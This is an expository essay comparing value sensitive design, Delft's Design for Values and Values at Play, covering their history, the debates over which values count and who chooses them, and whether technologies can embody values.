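# Value Sensitive Design, Delft's Design for Values and Values at Play

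## Where the three approaches came from and how they are connected

Value sensitive design (VSD), Design for Values and Values at Play are three academic approaches to building human values, such as privacy, fairness and safety, into technology during its design. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington in Seattle developed VSD. Design for Values comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and its best-known authors are the philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven and Ibo van de Poel. Mary Flanagan, Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum developed Values at Play in the United States, mainly through work on digital games.

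Van de Poel (2024) states in *Design for values* that the social and ethical consequences of a technology depend on how its makers designed it as well as on how people use it. All three groups share this assumption and reject the view that technology is a neutral tool whose good or bad effects depend entirely on its users. For example, if a web browser accepts every tracking file unless the user finds a hidden setting, most people will never find the setting and will end up with less privacy than the users of a browser that asks first. If design choices have such effects anyway, designers do better to think about them deliberately and early, while the design is still easy to change.

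### Stakeholders and three kinds of investigation

Much of the field's basic vocabulary comes from VSD. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never use it. For security cameras in an office lobby, the direct stakeholders include the guards who watch the screens and the manager who looks up a recording after a theft. Cleaners, visitors and people walking past the glass front are indirect stakeholders, because the system records them but they never use it. A design process that consults only customers and users would miss them. The same person can belong to both groups, such as a guard who is recorded while leaving through the lobby.

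VSD then asks the design team to combine three kinds of investigation, which together make up its tripartite methodology.

- Conceptual investigations are the thinking work. For the lobby, the team would list who is affected and decide what "privacy" and "safety" should mean in a semi-public space.
- Empirical investigations look at people. The team might interview guards and passers-by, or observe how guards actually use the screens.
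- Technical investigations look at the technology, either by examining existing products (how long do these cameras keep their recordings?) or by building something new, such as a camera that blurs the pavement outside.

The team can work in any order and is supposed to go back and forth. If interviews showed that passers-by cared less about being seen than about how long the footage was kept, the team would have to revise its definition of privacy to include storage time and look at the equipment again.

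An early project on web browsers followed this pattern with real software. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, the approach's main textbook, recount how in 1999 a team began a three-year study of cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise and track returning visitors. The team first divided informed consent into five criteria: disclosure and comprehension for "informed", and voluntariness, competence and agreement for "consent". They used these criteria to examine existing browsers, then designed new mechanisms for obtaining consent. Both Howe and Nissenbaum wrote papers with Friedman during this research, three years before the first paper on Values at Play.

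### Value sensitive design in Seattle

Friedman and Hendry trace VSD back to 1992, when Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn published an analysis of human agency and responsible system design. It ended with a call to study people's moral psychology as well. Van de Poel puts the start in the 1980s, but this is the earliest publication that the founders count. Friedman had studied at Berkeley with Elliot Turiel, who investigated how people tell moral rules from conventions, which helps explain the interest in psychology. VSD has relied on interviews and surveys ever since. The name first appeared in 1996, as the title of a short article by Friedman in the magazine *Interactions*. In the same year, Friedman and Nissenbaum published a paper on bias in computer systems.

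Three years later Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, and the three founded the Value Sensitive Design Lab. The US National Science Foundation paid for two workshops to build a community. Five people attended the first, in Washington, DC, in May 1999, and nearly 30 attended the second, in Seattle in September 2000. Nissenbaum went to both, and two philosophers of technology from the Netherlands, Philip Brey and Peter-Paul Verbeek, went to the second.

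Friedman and her colleagues developed Value Sensitive Design because, by their account, the four research communities already working on values and computing each left a gap. Computer ethicists analysed moral problems, and scholars of "social informatics" studied what computers did to organisations, but neither gave engineers much practical guidance. Of the two communities that did work on design, one built software for cooperation in offices, and the other, the mainly Scandinavian school of participatory design, gave workers a say in the systems they would have to use. Both concentrated on the workplace at a time when personal computers and the internet were moving into homes and schools. Friedman and her colleagues wanted a method for any setting. Around 2000 they decided not to specialise in one value, technology or group of users, reasoning that varied projects would expose the method's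 blind spots sooner.

Friedman and Hendry found more than 3,500 works containing the phrase "value sensitive design" in Google Scholar in January 2018. The number of new works had risen from 460 in 2010 to 935 in 2016. These counts include papers that mention VSD only in passing, so they show how well known the approach is but are weak evidence of how many designers follow it.

The founding generation is handing over but still publishing. The Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) lists Friedman as Co-Director Emerita of that University of Washington lab and Hendry as Faculty Associate. The second edition of their book came out in 2026. According to the VSD Lab, 40% of the material is new, including five additional methods. One of these is the values hierarchy, which van de Poel proposed in Delft in 2013.

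### Design for Values in Delft

The Delft group came to the same subject from moral philosophy. *ICT and Value Sensitive Design* (van den Hoven, 2007), a short programmatic paper, described developments in ethics and computing that were about to converge. In the first half of the twentieth century, ethicists had mostly analysed moral language. In the 1960s they turned to practical questions such as war, civil rights and abortion. Van den Hoven saw a third phase beginning, in which philosophers would also ask how to design institutions and technologies so that moral conclusions had a chance of being carried out. He credited John Rawls with an early step in this direction, because Rawls's theory of justice concerns principles for designing society's basic institutions. Computing researchers, meanwhile, had shifted their interest from machines to users, and were starting to let social needs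 drive research in their own right.

In the same paper, Van den Hoven named Friedman, Nissenbaum and the political theorist Langdon Winner as sources of the Delft approach. Winner had argued that artefacts can serve political purposes. Van den Hoven also drew on law. Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig had observed that software regulates behaviour much as statutes do, and officials at the Dutch and Canadian data protection authorities had concluded that lawyers could never check all data processing by hand, so software would have to enforce privacy rules itself.

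Public money then helped the idea spread beyond philosophy departments. The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research ran a programme on "responsible innovation" with a budget of 13 million euros between 2009 and 2014. In a contribution to Friedman and Hendry's book, van den Hoven and van de Poel write that the programme was drafted explicitly from a VSD perspective. The programme brought ethicists together with engineers and social scientists, on topics from nanotechnology to agriculture and health care. It covered a wider range of technology than Seattle's early projects, most of which concerned information systems.

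The Delft work is now based at the Delft Design for Values Institute, which five of the university's eight faculties founded: architecture; civil engineering; electrical engineering and computer science; industrial design; and technology, policy and management. All five have representatives on its management team. The institute is as much a teaching project as a research group, since one of its long-term aims is for every engineer and student at Delft to be able to design for values and account for their design choices.

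In 2026 the institute held sessions for teachers and an October workshop on dignity, on the grounds that designers have no shared understanding of what dignity requires in practice. It scheduled an internal research day for 1 December to introduce the second edition of its handbook and continue work on a common toolbox. Delft researchers are also extending the Envisioning Cards, the Seattle lab's prompts for helping designers think about stakeholders and long-term effects. Their "Global Extension Set", which adds cards on colonial history, global inequality and resource extraction, came out of a project on mining critical raw materials that involved an Indigenous organisation and an Ecuadorian arts collective. The Seattle textbook took up a Delft tool in the same year.

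### Values at Play

Values at Play is the smallest of the three approaches and the most closely tied to one kind of product, games. Flanagan is a game designer and artist, Nissenbaum is a philosopher known for her work on privacy, and Howe is a computer scientist and artist. They presented the approach in 2005 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in a paper that grew out of their work on a game meant to interest girls in programming. In 2007, Flanagan and Nissenbaum published a paper on a method for designing games with social and activist themes. Their 2014 book, *Values at Play in Digital Games*, remains the fullest statement of the approach.

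Values at Play had personal ties to VSD. Friedman and Hendry list Nissenbaum among their early collaborators and Howe among their former students, so two of the three people behind Values at Play had worked with Friedman before the project had a name. Because some of the ideas have the same authors, it is risky to treat agreement between the two approaches as independent confirmation that either is right.

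### Shared books and a joint workshop

The groups have also published one another's work. In 2008 van den Hoven, of Delft, and the Australian philosopher John Weckert edited *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*, which included a long chapter by Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum on embodying values in technology. The chapter brought the theory behind Values at Play to philosophers.

Seven years later, van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and van de Poel published the *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design*. The handbook begins with the traditions the editors draw on, including VSD and participatory design, and discusses general problems of method, such as conflicting values. Separate chapters cover single values, such as privacy, and fields of application, such as architecture and information technology. The Delft institute describes it as a book for ethicists, policy makers and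 designers. Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan, who had both trained with VSD's founders in Seattle, wrote the chapter on VSD, which explains and criticizes the approach.

Van den Hoven also set out in 2015 what the approaches have in common, and Friedman and colleagues repeat the list with approval. It consists of four claims:

1. Technology can express and embed values.
2. Technologies have real and sometimes hidden effects on the people whom they touch directly or indirectly.
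3. Explicit thinking about the values that designers put into technology is morally significant.
4. Designers should bring up questions of value early in the process.

Everyone could agree to this list because it leaves open which values count, who chooses them, and in what sense a device "embeds" them. The groups disagree on these points.

Friedman and Hendry in turn invited specialists to report on ten fields of application for their 2019 book, and van den Hoven and van de Poel wrote the part on engineering. In 2020, van den Hoven was a co-author with Friedman and Hendry of *The future of value sensitive design*.

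Researchers from Seattle and Delft organised a workshop together at the Lorentz Center in Leiden from 14 to 18 November 2016, where 41 researchers from Australia, Europe and the United States met to plan the next decade of VSD. The organisers were Friedman and Hendry from Seattle, van den Hoven and the computer scientist Catholijn Jonker from Delft, and Maaike Harbers, who had been a visiting scholar at the Seattle lab. Nineteen people had prepared for it at a one-day meeting in Aarhus the year before. According to *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021), participants wrote questions on sticky notes, reduced them to 13 topics by the third day, and then formed small groups that spent three and a half hours drafting the topics of their choice.

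Eight "grand challenges" came out of it:

- accounting for power
- evaluating VSD
- framing and prioritising values
- adoption by professionals and industry
- technology policy
- values and human emotions
- intelligent algorithms
- tensions between values

Five of the eight challenges were already on a list of 15 that Friedman and Hendry had drawn up in 2015. The ones on evaluation, emotions and algorithms were new. The Seattle and Delft groups worked closely on the challenges. Friedman wrote the one on evaluation with Vermaas, an editor of the Delft handbook, and van de Poel co-wrote the one on value tensions with two others. None of the Values at Play trio was on the list of participants. Their connection with Seattle is older than Delft's, but by 2016 most of the exchange was between Seattle and Delft.

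### Shifting names and the wider movement

All this borrowing has made the names somewhat confusing. Friedman and her colleagues considered "value-centered" and "value-based" design in the 1990s but rejected both because they seemed to imply that values would override every other technical consideration. "Value sensitive design" was broad at first. In the report of the 1999 workshop, it covered a wide range of projects, many by people who had probably never heard the term. Over the following years, however, most of the work that others cited as VSD came from Friedman or members of the lab, and in practice the term came to mean that one group's method. Friedman and Hendry describe the later years differently. They say they dropped the hyphen and then the capital letters because so many others had taken up the approach that it no longer worked as a brand.

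Van den Hoven used several names in turn. He wrote of "values for design" in 2005 and called his programme "Value Sensitive Design" in 2007, though his sources went well beyond Friedman. In the title of a chapter announced by the Delft Design for Values Institute (2025), he, Stefan Buijsman and Michael Klenk argue for a "Design for Values" approach to the ethics of artificial intelligence. Van de Poel now uses "design for values" as the umbrella term and treats VSD as one of several methods under it. A European paper from the 2000s that uses the term "value sensitive design" therefore may not follow the tripartite methodology.

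Values in Design is a third candidate for the general name, which Friedman, Hendry and Borning trace to a 2001 article by Nissenbaum. The name refers to a looser movement whose members study the values in existing systems and try to shape new ones. Nissenbaum led a Values in Design Council that advised research teams in a National Science Foundation programme on the future architecture of the internet. Cory Knobel and Geoffrey Bowker introduced the movement to a wide audience of computer scientists with a 2011 article in *Communications of the ACM*. Bowker had earlier studied, with Susan Leigh Star, how classification systems carry moral and political choices into everyday life. Values at Play belongs to this movement through Nissenbaum and applies its ideas to games.

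Other related approaches are narrower or closer to industry. In privacy by design, engineers focus on a single value, privacy, and protect it from the start. The data protection authorities that van den Hoven mentions helped spread this idea. Sarah Spiekermann, who took part in the Leiden workshop, developed value-based engineering by fitting elements of VSD into the step-by-step procedures that software companies already use. Engineers at the IEEE, the international professional association that sets many technical standards, drew on her 2015 book when they began work on P7000, a model process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design.

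## What counts as a value and who decides

People value many things, and no design can serve them all. Each of the three groups therefore needs to explain which values deserve attention and who may choose them.

### The definitions

VSD's account of values has changed over time. In 1997 Friedman was mainly concerned with human welfare and justice, and set aside personal tastes such as a preference for tea over soda. According to Friedman and Hendry, she drew on Turiel's psychology, which separates moral judgements (about fairness, rights or welfare) from conventional ones (about customs that keep social life running smoothly) and personal ones (about matters that are nobody else's business). Context can turn a personal choice into a moral one. Wearing a bathrobe is usually a personal choice, but many would consider it a moral offence at a dignitary's funeral because it shows disrespect. Friedman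 therefore preferred the term "human values" to "moral values".

By 2006, Friedman, Kahn and Borning defined a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their examples included children, friendship, good science, clean air and morning tea, which now counted as a value again. The 2019 textbook kept this broad definition but added the words "with a focus on ethics and morality".

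Van de Poel accepts the 2019 wording as a rough description, but objects that people can consider something important without its being morally valuable. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but that does not make discrimination valuable. He would rather use "value" only for what we have reason to value, whether or not we do.

In a set of lecture slides, van de Poel turns this idea into a definition and a test. Values are defined as properties of things that correspond to reasons for responding to those things positively. Under the test, a property is a value for a thing in a given context if, and only if, having it corresponds to a "pro tanto" reason to favour the thing, meaning a reason that counts in its favour but that other reasons can outweigh. Van de Poel applies the test to a car. Being safe would be a reason to favour the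 car, so safety is a value for cars. Being dangerous would not be a reason to favour it, and being red probably wouldn't be either, even though plenty of buyers like red cars. Red might pass the test for a fire engine, because the colour helps other drivers to see it coming. A safe car may still be a bad purchase because it costs too much, but safety remains a value, since a pro tanto reason does not have to outweigh the others.

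Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum start from values that people in a society share, without requiring that all of humanity share them. In their 2008 chapter, they treat the origin of values as unsettled and choose a "pragmatic middle-ground", assuming a "thin" set of values common to everyone and thicker sets that belong to groups of various sizes. Designers would look to moral and political philosophy for clear concepts and justification, and to empirical research for how the people concerned understand the values.

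### Racist stakeholders

Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* points out that some stakeholders may hold racist values, which is a hard case for any method that consults them. Suppose a team is designing a website for rented housing, and interviews show that many landlords want to sort applicants by race. Whether this wish counts as a value depends on which definition the team uses.

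| Definition | Does the landlords' wish count as a value? |
|---|---|
| VSD, 2006 | Yes, because a group of people considers it important |
| VSD, 2019 | Unclear, because a "focus" on morality directs attention without excluding anything |
| Van de Poel | No, provided that race is no reason to favour a way of choosing tenants |
| Values at Play | It depends: a racist society may share the wish, and moral philosophy would then have to rule it out |

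The Delft institute itself answers that racist values should play no role in the design process because nobody can morally justify them. Designers should still find out what the landlords think, since their views help predict whether they will use the site. The institute therefore separates social acceptance from moral acceptability. A product is socially accepted if the relevant stakeholders accept it, and morally acceptable if it respects all the relevant moral values, such as justice and privacy. A race filter might please every landlord but make the site morally unacceptable, and a morally acceptable site without the filter might fail because the landlords advertise elsewhere. Delft's designers aim for both, so they might look for features that landlords want for legitimate reasons, such as a reliable way to check an applicant's income.

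The institute's glossary lists affordability and ease of use as typical stakeholder values, and defines moral values as those that there are moral reasons to promote. Van de Poel's car test does not by itself separate moral values from other values. A low price passes the test because it gives buyers a reason to favour a car, but that does not make it a moral value. The designers have to judge which reasons are moral.

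### The case for adding an ethical theory

Noëmi Manders-Huits, then a doctoral researcher at Delft, based an objection to VSD on a similar distinction. She published the argument in a 2011 article, *What Values in Design?*, and it also forms a chapter of her thesis, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology*.

1. VSD collects what stakeholders find important and uses it to guide design.
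2. Some of what people find important has no moral weight. It may be a mere preference or whim, or rest on a mistake.
3. A method for building moral values into technology must be able to tell them apart from everything else that people find important.
4. VSD commits to no ethical theory that could do this, and offers no other way of doing it.

Manders-Huits concludes that VSD cannot justify its design choices unless its users add an ethical theory.

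An imagined medical system illustrates the problem. It advises patients with aneurysms on their treatment based on an online questionnaire, but doesn't show them how it reaches its advice or what the alternatives are. If many stakeholders said they feared for their autonomy, the designers would still not know what they meant by autonomy, whether they had understood the system, or how much their fear should count against other concerns. Manders-Huits sees the same weakness in a real study by Friedman, Nissenbaum and colleagues on how people see the risks of the web. In that study, 67% of users raised security and 49% raised privacy, but the researchers did little to define either concept, so it is hard to tell whether the respondents were worried about the same thing.

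Anyone who goes straight from such figures to a design decision is deriving an "ought" from an "is", which Manders-Huits calls the naturalistic fallacy. VSD's founders warned against this fallacy in 2006, citing the philosopher G. E. Moore, but in the same passage they wrote that values depend substantively on the interests and desires of people within a culture. Manders-Huits takes this statement to show that they were using a sociological idea of value rather than an ethical one.

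Not all VSD projects take their values from stakeholders. The study of browser cookies, for instance, began with an analysis of informed consent rather than a poll. But the team had chosen a value already recognised in ethics, so the designers of the housing site could not use its procedure to decide what to do with a wish that the landlords raised themselves.

Friedman and Hendry reply that each project should choose its own ethical theory. They argue that debates about morality may never end, so a method meant for many kinds of project should leave room for different theories. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, used care ethics, which stresses relationships and responsibilities, to design care robots for elderly people, and Mary Cummings used just war theory for the interface of a missile system. In effect, Friedman and Hendry leave it to the people who use VSD, not the method, to separate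 moral values from preferences. This division of labour is reasonable if teams do separate them, but the definition doesn't require them to.

Anders Albrechtslund argued in 2007 that VSD draws on ethical theories without making clear which ones, so a team could in principle follow the method in the service of Nazi values. Friedman and Hendry concede that people can use VSD to do harm but deny that it is neutral. A VSD team has to consider everyone the technology affects and deal with tensions between their values. On the housing site, the team would have to consider not only the landlords but also the harm to rejected applicants and their families. That makes it harder to build a racist filter through thoughtlessness, but it would not stop a team that had recorded the harm and decided that it did not matter. Friedman and Hendry write only that VSD "nudges" designers towards well-being, dignity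 and justice.

### The complaint about universal values

Other critics think VSD already assumes too much. In 2003 Friedman and Kahn published a list of 12 values with ethical import, including privacy, trust, autonomy and accountability. Courtesy was added in 2006. They also took what they called a "middle position" on universality, holding that some values are universal but that cultures express them differently. In their view, a design should be robust enough to support the value and adaptable enough for each culture to use in its own way. By 2006, the belief that some values are universal had become one of VSD's stated features.

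Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected in 2009 that the list favoured values computing researchers had already studied and could lead a team to overlook others. They wanted researchers to begin with the stakeholders, for instance by letting people use photographs to steer an interview towards what matters in their lives. Three years later Borning, one of the founders of the Seattle lab, joined the critics in a paper with Michael Muller. They warned that groups who believed in universal values had sometimes appointed themselves to uphold those values and forced them on others, with tragic results. They wanted VSD to take no position on universality and leave that question to individual researchers. They also wanted anyone publishing a list to explain who wrote it, which in VSD's case meant Western, upper-middle-class academics.

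Friedman and Hendry agree that the list is incomplete and that much of it comes from two Western ethical traditions, one centred on duties and the other on consequences. They also admit that an ambiguous sentence in the 2003 text seemed to give these 12 values a special claim on design resources, when Friedman and Kahn had meant human values in general. They still find lists useful, because without one every team would have to start from scratch. They report that VSD publications now often include a section on the researchers' own stance, as Borning and Muller had recommended.

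VSD's founders have retreated on universality. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) describes a vaguely permissive position in the early 2000s, then a firm claim that some values are universal, and finally a refusal in the 2019 textbook to give "a definitive answer".

The retreat weakens VSD less than it might seem, because universal agreement would not have answered Manders-Huits's objection. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) point out in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* that even if everyone held a certain value, this would not show that they ought to hold it. Manders-Huits adds that a shared word can cover opposite practices. Respect for dignity may mean treating everyone equally in one society, while in another, ideas about the dignity proper to men and women may help to keep women subordinate, so a team could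 not decide what to build just from knowing that both societies valued dignity.

### Which theory, if any

Jacobs and Huldtgren accept that VSD needs an ethical theory and ask what kind. They consider very general principles, such as the utilitarian rule of maximising overall well-being, too abstract to settle a particular design question. Reasoning only by comparison with earlier cases has the opposite fault, because it hides the principle that makes two cases alike. They recommend "mid-level" theories, such as the principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medicine. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant may disagree about why autonomy matters and still agree that medical researchers must respect it, so such principles suit a team whose members have different backgrounds. Jacobs and Huldtgren admit, however, that people can rank and balance the same principles very differently.

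Another of their candidates is the capability approach, which judges a society by what its members are really able to do and be. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* raises the same objection to VSD, that designers follow what stakeholders value without asking whether stakeholders ought to value it. But a team that adopts the capability approach still has to decide who draws up the list of capabilities. Friedman and Hendry note that the approach has its own dispute over lists. Martha Nussbaum endorses a definite list that every country should put in its constitution, while commentators read Amartya Sen as leaving the selection to each group.

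Van de Poel agrees with Manders-Huits that stakeholders' opinions are not enough, but he sees moral disagreement as a reason not to adopt a single moral theory. Moral theories conflict and there is no agreement on which is right, so picking one does not resolve disagreement among stakeholders. He does think theories can help designers understand particular values.

His slides consider four other possible sources of values, and he finds each of them insufficient alone:

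- Designers have biases and blind spots, and it is unjust for them to decide alone when their designs affect other people.
- Stakeholders may disagree with one another or overlook something of moral importance.
- An authoritative body, such as the European Union's expert group on artificial intelligence, tends to produce principles too general for a specific case.
- An AI system could elicit values from people, but would need moral assumptions to know which of them matter.

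Van de Poel suggests combining all five. He does not expect people to agree about values, but hopes they might agree on what counts as a proper argument. Jacobs and Huldtgren are more optimistic about agreement, since they expect rival theories to converge on practical principles. Both positions still let people with different moral theories work on one design.

### Whether Delft escapes the objection

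Delft's approach gives the right answer about the racist landlords, but only with a moral judgement that is missing from its definition of a value. It defines a value as a property that corresponds to a reason, without specifying which reasons are good, so a landlord could insist on having a reason. Few designers would be troubled by that, because they already reject racism.

A case without such agreement is harder. Suppose that some users of a photo-sharing service, women as well as men, want it to hide pictures of women from strangers for the sake of modesty. Their wish might express a moral value, a custom or a form of discrimination. Two careful people could apply van de Poel's test and disagree about which it is. Manders-Huits's demand for a way to tell moral values from the rest therefore applies to Delft too, although Delft's approach at least requires designers to ask whether something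 is a moral value.

To fill the gap, Van de Poel proposes collective moral deliberation, an idea he developed with Sjoerd Zwart. The participants examine whether the values stakeholders put forward are moral values, and stay open to values that no stakeholder has mentioned. Neither the designers nor their clients decide alone. The participants need not agree on everything. Van de Poel borrows from Rawls the idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same conclusion for different reasons. Users of the photo service might agree that everyone should control who sees their own pictures, some because they value modesty and others because they value freedom.

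Deliberation partly meets Manders-Huits's objection, since the thesis itself recommends deliberation over surveys. People who have to give reasons may discover that they misunderstood the technology or meant different things by "privacy". But a group can still reach a bad conclusion, especially if the people who would suffer from it are absent. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise can reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people and future generations. Deliberation carries the same risk unless someone makes sure that the interests of neglected groups are considered, and deciding which groups those are already requires a moral judgement.

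*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), by Evgeni Aizenberg and van den Hoven, has a firmer starting point, the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. It takes human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity from the Charter as the values that a design must respect. Designers then work with stakeholders to establish what these values require in each case. On the housing site, equality would rule out the race filter no matter how many landlords wanted it, but landlords and tenants could still help shape the rest of the design. Human rights also have a public standing that a design team's preferred moral theory lacks.

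Van de Poel's doubts about authoritative sources also apply to this proposal. An institution's endorsement of a value is also a fact, so appealing to its authority alone again derives an "ought" from an "is". An official list may reflect a legitimate consensus in society, but it can omit values that matter in a particular case, and designers still have to interpret it. In the photo service case, both sides could appeal to dignity. Human rights are more useful for ruling out clearly unacceptable designs than for choosing among the rest.

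### Who decides in practice

In published projects, researchers usually seem to make the initial selection. Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to artificial intelligence, 34 of which included a conceptual investigation. Most researchers who identified values at this stage worked from existing literature. Some then used interviews, workshops or focus groups to check whether the values mattered to stakeholders. This is roughly the order that Le Dantec and colleagues had warned against. Cociancig and Heuer excluded studies that altered or extended VSD, so they may have missed some projects that responded to the critics.

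Kathrin Bednar, working with Spiekermann, had participants analyse IT products using different ethical theories. The exercise encouraged creative thinking about values and helped reveal harms that various groups might suffer if a product became widely used. Bednar sees the findings as an argument for basing design on several ethical theories, which fits van de Poel's reluctance to choose just one. However, coming up with more values does not prove that they are the right ones. The participants also remained optimistic about the products and largely ignored their own critical arguments, which Bednar interprets as a bias in favour of new technology. Even when an ethical theory gives a design team good reasons to change or abandon a product, the team may carry on as before.

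## Whether a technology can embody values

A design team that has chosen to promote privacy or fairness still needs to know whether a product can embody such a value. If it can, the team can build the value in and check for it before release. If values depend entirely on the people who use the product, the team has nothing to check, and only the users deserve praise or blame.

Both sides of this dispute agree that artefacts affect what happens. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) retells a thought experiment by Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn in which a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, hoping to blow up a city. If the suitcase holds a small atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nobody is hurt. Peterson and Spahn accept that the bomb makes a moral difference but deny that it has a value apart from what people do with it.

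### The interactional stance

In VSD's interactional stance, a technology's features favour some values and hinder others, but the outcome also depends on users and context. VSD's founders reject the view that designers inscribe values in an artefact which then has the same effects everywhere, which would mean designers could fix those effects in advance. They also reject the view that social forces alone supply the values, since designers would then have no reason to design for them.

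Friedman and Hendry call these tendencies "value suitabilities". Their examples include video systems that let colleagues see into one another's offices. A system that transmits a blurred picture is better for privacy, while one that shows clearly who is there and what they are doing is better for keeping track of colleagues. Neither system determines how people will behave, since an employee who distrusts even the blurred camera can cover the lens.

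Jill Woelfer and Hendry studied how the effects of a printed flyer might change if someone put it online. The flyer listed when and where services for homeless young people were available, and the agencies that ran them gave it only to people who visited. Putting it online could make help easier to find, but a designer who wanted only that could also make the young people less safe, because abusive parents, pimps and drug dealers could find out where to look for them. Local businesses and homeowners might pay more attention to the services, for better or worse, and young people might have fewer reasons to talk to the adults at the agencies.

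Friedman and Hendry conclude that design teams should expect different groups to use a technology differently, and should keep studying its use after launch. A team may also decide not to build anything new. For example, if a brand of electronic voting machine has no reliable chain of custody, the team might recommend going back to the old mechanical, paper-based system.

### Nissenbaum and Values at Play

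Nissenbaum and her colleagues on Values at Play say more readily that systems embody values. In *How Computer Systems Embody Values*, Nissenbaum (2001) distinguishes ethical work on computing in which values are not the main subject of controversy from work in which the technology's values are part of the dispute. According to Dixon (2001), in *Computer Systems and Values*, Nissenbaum holds that information technology challenges people's existing commitments and that values also shape the technology. She called for "engineering activism" on behalf of values.

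Brey (2009) credits Nissenbaum with first formulating the "embedded values approach", which allows the ethics of a computer system to be evaluated separately from the ethics of using it. For instance, a critic could object to a browser that accepts every tracking cookie by default without accusing any user of wrongdoing.

Flanagan, Howe and colleagues (2008) conclude in *Embodying Values in Technology* that if technologies should ideally promote a society's moral and political values as well as efficiency and reliability, their designers are responsible for both. The list of things a good designer must consider has grown before, since software designers once overlooked usability and even safety. But deciding whether a particular system embodies a particular value requires a more precise definition of what it means to embody a value.

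### Van de Poel and Kroes's conditions

In 2014, van de Poel and his Delft colleague Peter Kroes proposed such a definition. An artefact embodies a value if it meets three conditions:

1. Designers designed the artefact for that value.
2. Using the artefact serves the value, under appropriate circumstances.
3. The second condition holds because of the first.

A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design it to protect people from floods and its design does keep them safe. A bread knife does not embody killing, even though a murderer can use one, because nobody designed it for that. Tollon reports that, for van de Poel and Kroes, the knife does not embody health either, because health is not part of its function, even though cutting bread may contribute to health. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody human well-being, because it does not contribute to well-being even though its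 makers designed it to.

The third condition excludes lucky accidents, such as a lock that doesn't work but rattles so loudly that burglars run away. Its makers designed it for security and it does make the house more secure, but not because of their design. This condition fits van de Poel's view that values correspond to reasons for favouring a thing, because it requires those reasons to come from the artefact itself.

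Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish three kinds of value. The intended value is the one the designers were aiming for. The embodied value is one they aimed for and that the artefact serves when people use it properly. The realised value is the one that actually results. If a self-driving car kills someone in a freak accident, it did not realise safety on that occasion, but it may still embody it.

The distinction also helps designers decide what to fix. If a car is safe in proper use but drivers misuse it, better training or rules may be enough. If the design is unsafe, the engineers have to change the car. And if the car causes a kind of harm that nobody considered, they need to add a value to the ones they were aiming for.

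### Harm that nobody intended

The intention condition is a problem when a product regularly does harm its designers never intended. Van de Poel discusses a recommender system, a program that chooses what to show each customer. Its designers want to serve customers, but the program keeps showing them views like their own, which helps spread falsehoods. Under the three conditions, the program does not embody untruth, because its designers did not intend this effect.

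Van de Poel admits that this answer may seem wrong. He keeps the condition because, he argues, every possible misuse would otherwise count and the bread knife would embody killing. He also holds that once a harm occurs systematically, the designers have a duty to design against it. Until they fulfil that duty, the recommender fails to embody truth, which is a different criticism from saying that it embodies untruth.

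Bias is a harder test. In a 1996 paper, Friedman and Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguished three types by origin:

- **Pre-existing bias** comes from society or from individuals, and can enter a system deliberately or without anyone noticing.
- **Technical bias** comes from technical limits or decisions. A site that lists firms alphabetically, for example, may always put the same ones on the first page.
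- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, for example when a bank installs a cash machine with long written instructions in an area where many people cannot read.

Only some of this bias meets van de Poel and Kroes's conditions. If the housing site's programmers add a race filter because landlords asked for one, the site embodies discrimination. If they instead use prejudiced landlords' past decisions to train a program that scores applicants, and never notice the prejudice, the same applicants may lose the same homes. But the program does not embody discrimination, because nobody designed it to discriminate.

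This verdict is reasonable for emergent bias, which nobody could find by examining the product alone, but it is much less convincing for the other two types. An auditor could find the unfairness by testing the scoring program before any landlord used it, much as an engineer can measure the height of a dike. An inspector who looked only for embodied values would miss much of what is wrong with the program, although Van de Poel could still say that it fails to embody fairness and that its makers must change it.

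Changing the program would not rid the landlords of their bias, either. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) ends by stressing a collective duty to remedy the social origins of bias as well as to counter it in software.

### Klenk's alternative

Michael Klenk, also of Delft, argued against using designers' intentions to decide which values a technology embodies. His first objection is that other people often cannot find out what the designers intended. A designer might choose wood because it is cheap, local, healthy or pleasant to touch, and the finished object will not show which. Design documents can help, but they may be lost, and they do not settle every case. If a second manufacturer makes an exact copy of a product for a different purpose, the two identical objects have different histories, and it is unclear whose intentions count.

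Klenk's second objection is that if the designer's intentions fix a product's value, that value cannot change later, except by disappearing when the product stops serving it. Yet people often put products to new uses, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players.

Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal. A chair affords sitting, though only to someone of the right size. In Klenk's definition, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it affords some group of people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to respond to positively or negatively. An AK-47 makes it likely that someone who tries to kill will succeed. There is reason to oppose that ability, so the rifle embodies a negative value, whatever its designer intended and even if nobody ever fires it.

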